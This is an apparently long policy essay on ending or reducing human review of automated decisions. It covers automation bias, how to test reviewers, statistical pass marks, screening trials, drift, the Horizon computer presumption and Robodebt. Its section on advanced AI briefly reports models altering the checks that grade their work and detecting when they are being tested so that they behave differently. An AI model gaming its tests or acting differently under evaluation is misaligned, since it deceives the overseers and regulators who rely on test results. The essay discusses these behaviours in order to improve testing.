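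Airports use a partial remedy that the EDPS recommends as a model. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught each one. A benefits office could add one invented wrong refusal to each official's daily files, which would take about 4% of the official's time. These planted errors would keep officials alert and give the office a running estimate of *d*. But they would have to resemble the system's real errors, or officials would just become good at spotting fakes.

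### Reviewers in public offices

Evidence from public offices is harder to interpret because the errors aren't planted, so researchers may not know which recommendations were wrong. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system was right 95% of the time, the 5% they rejected could have been all of its mistakes or none of them. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, also measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. A high agreement rate is worrying only if many of the recommendations were wrong.

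In Poland, the problem lay more clearly with how the employment service managed its advisers. From 2014 to 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS describes them as overworked, poorly trained and without clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff who were supposed to check debt notices had targets that rewarded them for issuing more.

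An adviser whose manager forbids overrides will neither correct the system's errors nor add new ones, however good or bad the adviser's judgment. Laboratory experiments can't measure the effect of this pressure because participants don't answer to a manager.

The employer's interests can also influence reviewers who are free to decide. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran field experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some received them from a system without that design, and others received none. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Officials in a ministry that wants to save money might therefore be better at finding claims to refuse than at finding claims that were wrongly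 refused.

### Dropping review or repairing it

If reviewers miss most of a system's errors, an agency could end human review, or it could give reviewers more time, better information and fewer files. Lobel and the EDPS could accept the same experimental findings and still make opposite recommendations. Which response is better depends largely on whether anyone can fix human review at a reasonable cost.

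*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* offers some evidence that physicians make better use of AI advice when they are shown how reliable it is. In this randomised trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Three of its recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic-light signal and a numerical rating of each recommendation's likely reliability. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians.

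The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the warning lights may have helped a lot or hardly at all. The ratings were averages of judgements by three other language models. If all three shared ChatGPT's mistake, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and might trust it more than before.

The EDPS bases its practical advice on the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. It says organisations should train reviewers on examples of the system's failures, give them enough time, and make sure nobody suffers for overriding the system. Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the system's. That should reduce automation bias, but they would then have to decide each case from scratch, and the office would save little by using the software.

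An office can also improve review by choosing more carefully which files officials read. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on their competence. Sending officials the most doubtful cases raises *p* in the break-even rule for the files they read, so even mediocre reviewers can do more good than harm.

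Human review could catch far more errors if it focused on the decisions most likely to be biased. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by how strongly bias seemed to have affected each one. The top 5% included 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% under random selection. The top 1% alone included half of the harmed candidates, so extending review to 5% added only five percentage points. Reviewing the top 5% would still miss 45% of the harmed candidates, and reviewers would have to recognise the harm in the files they did see.

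*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar approach for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. An AI system flags possible payment errors, and staff check the flagged cases before they authorise payment. The simulation assumes that 80% of flags are right and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they review. That correction rate is far better than the radiologists managed, though a data-entry error is usually easier to confirm than a wrong reading of a mammogram. A government that relied on the simulation would still need to measure how often staff correct real errors, because the simulation only assumes that rate.

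The simulation also assumes that AI can't find income the applicant never reported, since the documents usually contain no sign of it. The carer's file has a similar gap, so a more careful reading wouldn't help her, but a phone call might. The radiologists had the evidence in front of them and many still accepted the wrong suggestion, so they would need a different safeguard, such as rating the image before seeing the suggestion.

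None of this would help with Htin's tumour detector. But in an office like the Polish employment service, managers could lift the ban on overrides at almost no cost and then find out how good the advisers were.

Weak human review isn't evidence that the system works well. If 5% of its refusals are wrong and officials catch almost none of them, claimants suffer nearly the same harm with or without the officials. The EDPS warns that organisations may accept a defective system because they expect people to catch its mistakes. It wants public evaluation and approval before a system goes into use, much as Green does.

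### The AI Act's duty to make reviewers aware

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will treat a notice in the instructions as enough, and argue that the Act should be read as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias.

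The trial in Pakistan supports them, because its physicians had taken a 20-hour course that taught them to evaluate AI output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but a warning in a manual is unlikely to help more than the course did.

Workload and working conditions, which the deployer controls, also affect automation bias. Article 14 puts the explicit duty regarding this bias on the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26, which requires deployers to appoint competent and trained overseers, can be read as giving deployers a similar duty, but the Act doesn't say so expressly.

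A law that warns only against trusting the system too much could lead providers to encourage overseers to reject good outputs, which Laux and Ruschemeier call overcorrection. Suppose repeated warnings led the officials in the illustration to catch 60% of errors instead of 50%, but to overturn 3% of correct refusals instead of 1%. If the system was wrong 2% of the time, they would catch 120 errors and create 294. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU may have accepted some such mistakes in order to protect human autonomy. A legislature could reasonably make that choice, but it should have some idea how many wrong overturns it is accepting.

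Enforcing the duty would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single approval rarely shows whether an official trusted the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists to examine records, such as the times of officials' decisions, for signs of inattention. Courts would have little need for this expertise in extreme cases, such as an official approving 40 refusals in ten minutes.

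### Testing the reviewers

A better approach is to test reviewers before a law relies on them or removes them. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with empirical tests. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that overseers have had training and that the system has a stop button. An empirical test measures whether overseers notice and correct bad outputs when they work with the system. Checklists are inexpensive, but an office could meet every item and still miss nearly every wrong refusal. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by requiring an empirical test when the checklist leaves doubt.

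Laux and Ruschemeier say that empirical testing could become the "gold standard", but they doubt that European legislators or standards bodies will require something so expensive for every high-risk system. A performance-triggered sunset makes the expense easier to justify, because the agency already must pay to test the software and hopes to save the reviewers' wages for years afterwards.

The trials with doctors show how to design such a test. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the trial in Pakistan, assigns physicians to groups at random, and the reviewers who score their answers don't know which group each physician was in. A benefits agency could test review on real cases by sending a random half of refusals to officials and issuing the rest directly. A separate team would then investigate some cases from each half from scratch, phoning claimants where necessary, without knowing which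 cases officials had reviewed. The difference between the two halves would show what review had achieved under ordinary working conditions, including pressure from managers.

Claimants in the unreviewed half would lose a protection during the trial, although the agency could correct any mistakes the investigators found. An agency that has already moved to a 10% sample doesn't need a separate experiment if it picks the sample at random. It can compare those claimants with the other 90%, and only has to pay for the investigations.

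Comparing error rates with and without human review would require investigating many cases. If the system wrongly refused 1% of cases and review halved that rate, investigating 1,000 cases from each group would turn up about ten wrong refusals without review and five with it. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

Planting errors makes *d* easier to measure but barely helps measure *f*. In the earlier example of 500 old files with 25 planted errors, suppose officials also wrongly overturned five of the 475 correct refusals. Their true rate of wrong overturns could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%. Even if the agency knew that officials caught exactly half of all errors, their break-even point could be anywhere from 0.7% to nearly 5%. An agency might therefore spend a good deal on a test and still not know whether its reviewers were helping.

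Both kinds of test also need somebody to know the right answer. That is easy for a claimant's date of birth but much harder for fairness. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The provider has said that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's, and the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. A reviewer might call the result unfair, or might reasonably discount it because the groups are so small that selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. If the testers can't say which response is right, they can't count either as an error caught or created.

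Test results may also go out of date. Langer and colleagues ask whether an organisation should repeat its tests after every software update or change of staff. A benefits office that tested its officials in January might have lost half of them by June, and their replacements might never have decided a claim without the software.

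## What a system would have to prove

Suppose the benefits system makes 40 errors in its 5,000 cases, a rate of 0.8%. It meets the condition in the benefits clause, so officials stop reviewing 90% of refusals. But the result doesn't show that the system is wrong less than 1% of the time, because a slightly worse system could have made as few errors by chance. The error rate also doesn't show who suffered the errors, how much harm they did, or whether officials would have avoided them.

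A legislature that wants to rely on a test has to say what the test must establish. At a minimum, it should require an independent assessor to compare a fixed version of the software fairly with people under real working conditions, using weights for different harms, and to report separate results for each affected group.

### Criteria for a pass

A fair test compares the system alone with the system plus an official, assigns cases at random, and gives officials their usual time and information. The system will look better than it is if officials who normally phone claimants get only the file, and worse if officials who normally rush through 40 files in a morning get a quiet week for the test.

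The pass mark should reflect how much harm each error does. In 5,000 claims, a generous system might make 40 errors, wrongly paying 35 people and wrongly refusing five, while a strict system might make 20, all of them wrongful refusals. If the legislature considers a wrongful refusal ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, the generous system's errors count for 85 and the strict system's for 200, even though the strict system has the lower error rate.

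An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Perhaps 100 of the 5,000 claimants recently moved from abroad and have incomplete work records. If ten of the 40 errors were in their cases, their error rate would be 10%, while everybody else's would be about 0.6%. The system would still pass because its overall error rate would be 0.8%. A drafter could prevent this by setting a maximum error rate for each group, though the assessor would then need many more cases from the small groups.

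Old case files are the easiest test material to get, because the office already has them and each one records a decision. But some of those decisions will be wrong, and old files can't show how claimants and officials will behave once the system is in use. Medicine has the same problem. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* notes that most studies of AI in breast screening have used historical data, which limits what they can show about its effect on clinical practice.

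Both the provider and the agency benefit if the system passes, so neither should choose the cases, define an error or mark the answers. Errors should also be defined before anyone sees the results. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any form of human oversight in hindsight as the best possible one. An agency could excuse errors in the same way. After a poor result, it might decide that refusing the carer was correct after all, because the refusal matched the information in the file.

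### How many cases are enough

The arithmetic is simplest when a system makes no serious errors during assessment. If its true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, the system would get through *n* cases without a serious error less than one time in 20, so an assessor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound.

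| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Even if physicians found no serious error in the 1,250 cases that Doctronic's first two phases originally covered, the true rate of serious errors could still be about one in 400. That rate may be acceptable for a skin cream but would be alarming for a blood thinner. To show that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 was dangerous, a regulator would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

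Most systems will make some errors, which raises the bound. For 40 errors in 5,000 cases it is about 1.04%, so the benefits system's results don't show that its true error rate is below 1%. To show that, it could make at most 38 errors, but the benefits clause allows 49. This looser test lets through some systems that should fail. A system with a true error rate of 1.1% would pass in nearly a quarter of attempts. If its provider could try five times with fresh cases, the chance of at least one pass would be about 73%. A law should therefore limit the number of attempts, or make the assessor count the failed ones too.

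The stricter test also fails some good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.8% should pass, but more often than not it would make more than 38 errors in 5,000 cases and fail. The remedy is a longer test, because with 20,000 cases and the same standard of proof, that system would pass about 90% of the time.

All of this concerns claims in general, and a low error rate is harder to prove for smaller groups of claims. If only 1,000 of the 5,000 cases were refusals, the assessor could find at most four wrong ones and still be confident that the error rate for refusals was below 1%. For the 100 claimants with incomplete records, even a perfect result would not rule out an error rate of 3%.

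Fixed pass marks look more precise than they are because they rest on limited samples. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows Legion four disagreements in 250 requests, but with that result the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The mark is useful as a rule for moving to the next phase, but a pass doesn't prove that the system agrees with physicians 98% of the time.

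### Agreement and correctness

If officials agree with the system in 95 of 100 refusals, the true agreement rate is probably between about 89% and 98%. That range is wide, and agreement doesn't show how often the refusals are right.

Suppose a separate team investigates those 100 refusals and finds that the officials were wrong in four of them. The system could still have made anywhere from one to nine errors. If all four mistakes were among the five disagreements, the system was right in those four cases and wrong only in the fifth. If all four were among the agreements, the system made the same four mistakes and was also wrong in all five disagreements. The agreement rate is 95% in both cases.

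The higher number is a real danger because the officials and the system usually work from the same file, as they would in the carer's case. To measure errors, an assessor needs evidence that neither the system nor the reviewer used, such as what the claimant says in a call or, in medicine, what later happens to the patient.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Swedish researchers ran a test of that kind in MASAI, a trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either the standard reading of each mammogram by two radiologists or reading with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas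 for the radiologists to examine.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. They also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 under standard reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the evidence.

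A higher detection rate is encouraging but not conclusive, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm and the count leaves out cancers that radiologists missed. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

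Lund University announced the result in *AI support in breast cancer screening* as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. The numbers are correct, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's main result was that AI-supported reading was "non-inferior", meaning that it was not worse by more than 20%, a margin the researchers had set beforehand. The upper limit of 18% was just within that margin.

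A sunset clause would need a margin of this kind, and the legislature would have to choose it, not statisticians. At the standard group's rate, 20% more interval cancers would mean about 35 extra cases for every 100,000 women. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the health service does with the radiologists' time and how much a later diagnosis harms the women.

Other results were clearer. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result. Gommers and colleagues found that the improvement held across ages and levels of breast density, and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue.

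MASAI meets most of the criteria for a fair test. It compared the new arrangement with the one in use, on real patients, and judged both by disease outcomes. Cancer charities and public bodies funded it. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial is evidence for removing the second radiologist from most readings and can't show what would have happened without any radiologist.

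A different Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to answering that question. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a plausible range of 0.93 to 1.04. But this was a paired trial, so the AI and the radiologists read the same mammograms. It is good evidence of what the software can find, but it didn't test a service in which women depend on the software alone.

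The review also shows why a pass for one arrangement shouldn't count towards another. It pooled the detection results from MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study into a ratio of 1.13, but advised against using that figure because the studies addressed different questions. In the Korean programme, for instance, a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so AI supports that radiologist rather than replacing a second one.

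Good evidence of this kind takes years to produce. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the final results appeared in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, but nobody could yet know the rate of interval cancers. A hospital buying a newer version of the software today would need some reason to believe that results from 2021 and 2022 still apply to that version.

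### Smear tests without a human reader

American regulators went further with smear tests in the 1990s. In a smear test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist searches a slide of them for abnormal ones. On 5 May 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AutoPap, an automated system that could do the first reading. The approval record, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, allows it to classify up to 25% of the slides it successfully processes as needing no further review. The laboratory could report those slides as negative and file them "without human eyes examining the slide", according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009).

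An earlier version of AutoPap only rechecked slides that people had already read, to look for abnormalities they had missed. Its maker, NeoPath, then applied for approval as a first reader. The supporting study covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories and tested the device as laboratories would use it, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. A panel of outside advisers to the FDA judged the company's data and voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, as The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* reported.

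AutoPap's approval covered only conventionally prepared smears and excluded slides that laboratories had designated as high-risk. When laboratories began to prepare slides with a newer, liquid-based method, the device needed a separate approval, which came in 2001. A performance-triggered sunset could similarly limit a pass to the task that the assessor tested.

AutoPap also had to select at least 15% of slides for a second manual review. Pantanowitz and colleagues compare this with the ordinary American requirement to recheck 10% of negative slides. Because a second manual review implies a first, the check seems to have covered slides that people had already read, not the quarter that nobody looked at. If so, a laboratory would have learned little from it about the mistakes in that quarter.

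A British trial, *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), later tested these unread slides using samples from nearly 73,000 women in Greater Manchester. Staff read about two-thirds of the samples both with and without automated help, and the worse result determined each woman's care, so no woman in this part of the trial lost the protection of the ordinary reading. A benefits office could copy this during a test by paying a claimant whenever either the system or the official would have paid.

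AutoPap's successor marked 22% of slides as needing no further review. Those slides included only 3.1% of the cases of serious precancerous change or cancer that the trial detected. Kitchener and colleagues estimate that the laboratory would have missed less than 1% of such cases if it had skipped further review only for routine screening samples.

In guided reading, automated equipment picked out the suspicious parts of each slide and a human reader examined them. This was 8% less sensitive than ordinary manual reading. In most of the missed cases, the equipment had shown the reader the abnormality, but the reader had failed to recognise it. The researchers recommended against guided reading, but thought that leaving some slides unread deserved further consideration.

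MAVARIC is therefore a reason to doubt that keeping a human involved is always the cautious choice, but it gives only limited support for ending human review. The software had picked out the slides least likely to be abnormal, so its success with them doesn't show that it could have handled the other 78%. The 3.1% is also a share of only the disease that the trial detected. If both the software and the manual reader had missed an abnormality, the woman might never have had the examination that would reveal it.

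Newer software doesn't necessarily involve less human review. The FDA describes the AI in Hologic's Genius system, which is also used for smear tests, as assisting people who review digital images of the slides.

### What a sample can still detect

A system that passes its assessment will still make mistakes. Once officials stop reviewing refusals, people check only the cases that are appealed. The office then can't tell whether the system is getting worse, and it has no recent human decisions to compare with those of the next version.

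A random sample keeps part of the supply, but a small sample reveals little. If 1% of refusals are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong refusal, and a sample of 50 has a 39% chance. The office would need a sample of about 300 to raise the chance to 95%. Reviewers may also miss errors in the sample. If they catch half of the errors they see, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 falls to 39%.

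Detecting a change in the error rate is harder than detecting an error. Suppose the office checks 100 refusals a month, its reviewers catch every error, and the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. If two errors in a month trigger an alarm, the office will get a false alarm in about one month in four while the rate is still 1%, and no alarm in about 40% of months after it doubles. Raising the threshold to five errors almost eliminates false alarms, but then even a rise to 5% would trigger no alarm in about 44% of months. The office could do better by combining results over several months, but the warning would come later.

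These probabilities depend on the number of cases in the sample and hardly at all on the share of all cases it represents. A national agency that issues 100,000 refusals a month and checks 10% has 10,000 checked cases, enough to measure a 1% error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. A small office with 200 refusals a month checks 20, and has an 18% chance of finding even one error at that rate. The benefits clause's 10% sample is therefore larger than the agency needs and nearly useless for the small office. Utah's monthly samples of 5% to 10% have the same weakness if a pilot has few patients. Drafters should set a minimum number of cases.

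The sample also has to be random if the office wants to estimate the overall error rate. A high error rate among the most doubtful files may be a poor guide to the rest, so an office that also sends those files to reviewers should keep their results separate from the random sample's.

Software can also keep checking every case after people stop. In its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic proposes to have a language model review all patient interactions. This is cheap and could catch obvious faults quickly. But a language model may miss the same mistakes as the system it reviews, so people would still need to check some of the cases it had approved.

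### Drift

Drift, a change in performance after testing, can make a test result out of date even if nobody changes the software. Suppose 0.5% of the benefits system's refusals are wrong for people with steady work histories, and 4% are wrong for people with irregular ones. If the second group makes up 10% of refusals, the overall error rate is 0.85%. A recession that raised that group's share to 30% would increase the overall rate to 1.55%. The system would no longer meet the 1% standard, even though its error rate for each group had not changed.

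An office that checked 100 refusals a month would expect to find about 10 errors a year before the recession and 19 a year after it. It might need most of a year to be sure that something had changed. If it also recorded each claimant's work history, it could see the share of irregular histories rising long before it had found enough errors to prove a problem.

Changes outside the system can have the same effect. Parliament might recognise another good reason for leaving a job, or employers might start using a form that records resignations differently. Claimants also adapt. If a website advises people to use a phrase because applications containing it succeed, the phrase will become weaker evidence that a claim is genuine.

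Changes to the software are easier to see because somebody has to make them, but they may still be frequent. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes plans to feed clinical outcomes back into its AI's training and regularly update its safety settings. These updates may well improve the system, but the first 250 patients and the next 1,000 could then have used noticeably different versions, and their combined results would not measure the performance of either one.

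A strict rule would cancel the pass after every change to the system. That would protect claimants from untested versions, but it would discourage the provider from correcting known faults, because each correction would bring back full review. A more workable rule would match the new test to the change. For a minor correction, the provider could run the new version on a large set of old cases and explain every decision that changed. A new underlying model, or a new type of claim, would require a full test and a return to human review until the system passed.

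The assessor should keep some test cases secret. If the provider can see them all, its developers may improve the system's answers to those cases without improving its decisions in general, even if they don't mean to cheat.

### Tests of advanced AI

These problems get worse when a system is built on a general-purpose AI model. The supplier may offer as evidence the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with recorded answers. Some of those answers can be wrong. If 2% were, a perfect system would score 98% and appear to make twice as many errors as the benefits clause allows. A system could score 100% only by reproducing the mistakes, perhaps because its developers had trained it on the answers. OpenAI found flawed items when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, in 2026.

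A model may also get a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the check that decides whether the repair works. The testers must then decide whether to count the attempt as a failure, leave it out or accept it as a success. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, showed in June 2026 that a model's result can depend on how the testers count such cheating. A law that set a pass mark without saying how to count it would leave the choice to whoever ran the test.

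In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported that some models can also detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could pass and then perform worse in ordinary use. Testers can make this less likely by mixing invented cases with real ones, but the invented cases have to be convincing. Random checks on real decisions avoid most of the difficulty because there is no separate test to detect. The office can only make those checks once the system is deciding real claims, so it needs people to review the decisions during that period.

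## Whether oversight can be restored when trust proves misplaced

If the benefits office issues 1,000 refusals a week, reading all of them takes nine or ten officials, while reading a 10% sample takes one. Once the system passes its assessment, the office keeps one reviewer and the others find work elsewhere. Two years later, a software update raises the share of wrong refusals from 1% to 3%, and the minister wants full review back. Hiring and training replacements takes six months. In that time about 23,400 refusals go out unread, and roughly 700 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch half the errors they see, full review would have stopped about 350 of these.

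This minister at least knows about the problem and wants to solve it. In a real office, nobody may notice the wrong refusals, the ministry may already have spent the money it saved, and tribunals may have grown used to trusting the system. These obstacles matter more the longer they delay the return of full review. A small chance of trusting a bad system is tolerable if full review can return within a week, but much less tolerable if its return takes ten years.

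### How a reduction becomes hard to undo

With fewer reviewers, the office sees fewer of the system's errors. If it used to overturn ten refusals a week and now overturns one, it may be reviewing only a tenth as many, but a manager who sees only the totals could conclude that the system has improved.

Experienced officials also leave, and those who stay get less practice. The office then lacks the experienced people it needs to train replacements.

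The savings from reducing review also make it harder to restore. When wage costs fall, a finance ministry will usually cut the next budget to match, so restoring review means asking for new money. Companies can come to depend on the savings too. Nolla Health could hardly keep its acne app so cheap if a physician had to read every prescription indefinitely. Anyone who relies on the savings has a reason to dispute the evidence when something goes wrong.

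Finally, courts and tribunals may begin to presume that the system is right, particularly once it has passed an assessment. But the overall error rate is a poor guide to the cases that reach a tribunal. In the earlier example, nine of the 900 unread refusals (1%) were wrong, but among the 50 that claimants appealed, three (6%) were wrong. A tribunal that relied on the 1% figure would side with the system too readily.

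These obstacles reinforce each other. A ministry that finds few errors will struggle to justify paying for reviewers, and with fewer reviewers it will find even fewer errors.

### Horizon and the computer presumption

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal court in England and Wales once had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had operated properly at all relevant times, and that any faults had not affected its output. Baroness Chakrabarti described the rule in a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

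Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms. The Commission accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry errors, and proposed nothing to replace the section. Since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

Sub-postmasters, who ran local Post Office branches under contract, had to make good any shortfall in their accounts. A fault in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could produce a shortfall that looked exactly like one caused by carelessness or theft. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data.

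A sub-postmaster who blamed the computer needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the technical records. Chakrabarti argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases. In a later debate on the same bill, published on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how an accused person could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. A benefits claimant would face the same problem if a tribunal asked them to prove that the software had gone wrong.

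The presumption's own share of the harm is less clear. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on a journalist's site about the affair, says its author knows of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption.

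Both points weaken the claim that repealing section 69 caused the convictions. An organisation willing to hide faults might also have falsely assured the court that Horizon was working. Still, a presumption can influence a case without anyone quoting it. A lawyer who knows that the court will presume the computer was working may advise a client with no technical evidence to plead guilty. Section 69 would at least have given the defence a reason to ask what checks the Post Office had made.

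The Post Office resisted correction for years. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed the independent investigators it had hired and ended its mediation scheme, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. It spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop sub-postmasters proving that Horizon had caused their shortfalls. The High Court found in their favour in December 2019, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash convictions in bulk.

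The Post Office had an obvious interest in defending Horizon because it had prosecuted people based on the system's figures. The same dispute continues over Capture, an earlier program that branches installed from floppy disks. The government has agreed to compensate those affected, but Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction. Flinders (2026) reported in June, in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a clear case that the convictions were unsafe.

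### Trying to bring back the old rule

Reform of the presumption has been slow, even though ministers accept that the Horizon cases exposed its flaws. The government asked for views in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. A month later she proposed a more flexible version that would have let a court accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

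She withdrew that amendment on 10 March after talks with the minister, Baroness Levitt. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had the impression from a meeting that Levitt preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. He thought this might be right, but said it would leave the presumption in place.

On 1 May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), also mention "potentially severe consequences" if courts needed proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee did not return to the subject at its June meeting. Twenty-seven years after the repeal, the reform under discussion was much narrower than the rule Parliament had removed.

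The committee's concern is understandable, because far more evidence now comes from computers than in 1999, and a strict rule might require proof about every phone that had stored a text message. The Ministry of Justice has considered treating ordinary digital material, such as messages, differently from evidence that software itself generated. The research project Probable Futures has warned in a submission to the government that reform would also need money for technical expertise and for training judges. Courts have had a generation to build their procedures around the easier rule, so restoring the old one would now cost much more than keeping it would have.

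Other countries show that a stricter rule is workable. Citing a letter from Levitt, Arbuthnot told the Lords that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authenticating evidence. In the United States, a federal committee has proposed a rule for AI-generated evidence. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* explains that if a party offered such evidence without an expert witness, the evidence would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony.

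Chakrabarti's second amendment is the most useful model for a benefits law. It would have required proof only where somebody had a reasonable basis for doubt, sparing the courts most of the work that section 69 created. A law on automated refusals could similarly require the agency to prove that its system had worked properly whenever a claimant raised a plausible objection, regardless of the system's assessment score.

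### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency removed its officers from a calculation they had previously checked. Before then, according to the overview from the Royal Commission into the scheme (reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2023), the Department of Human Services treated a difference between a person's reported income and tax office data as a reason to look more closely. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file, asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation, and if necessary required the employer to say what it had paid and when.

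Under Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, the department could claim a debt based on the tax data even if neither the recipient nor the employer had confirmed it. The scheme spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and compared the average with each fortnight's benefit.

In a simplified example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she receives benefits for the other half. Her tax record shows A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to owe A$5,850, although a phone call would have shown that she owes nothing.

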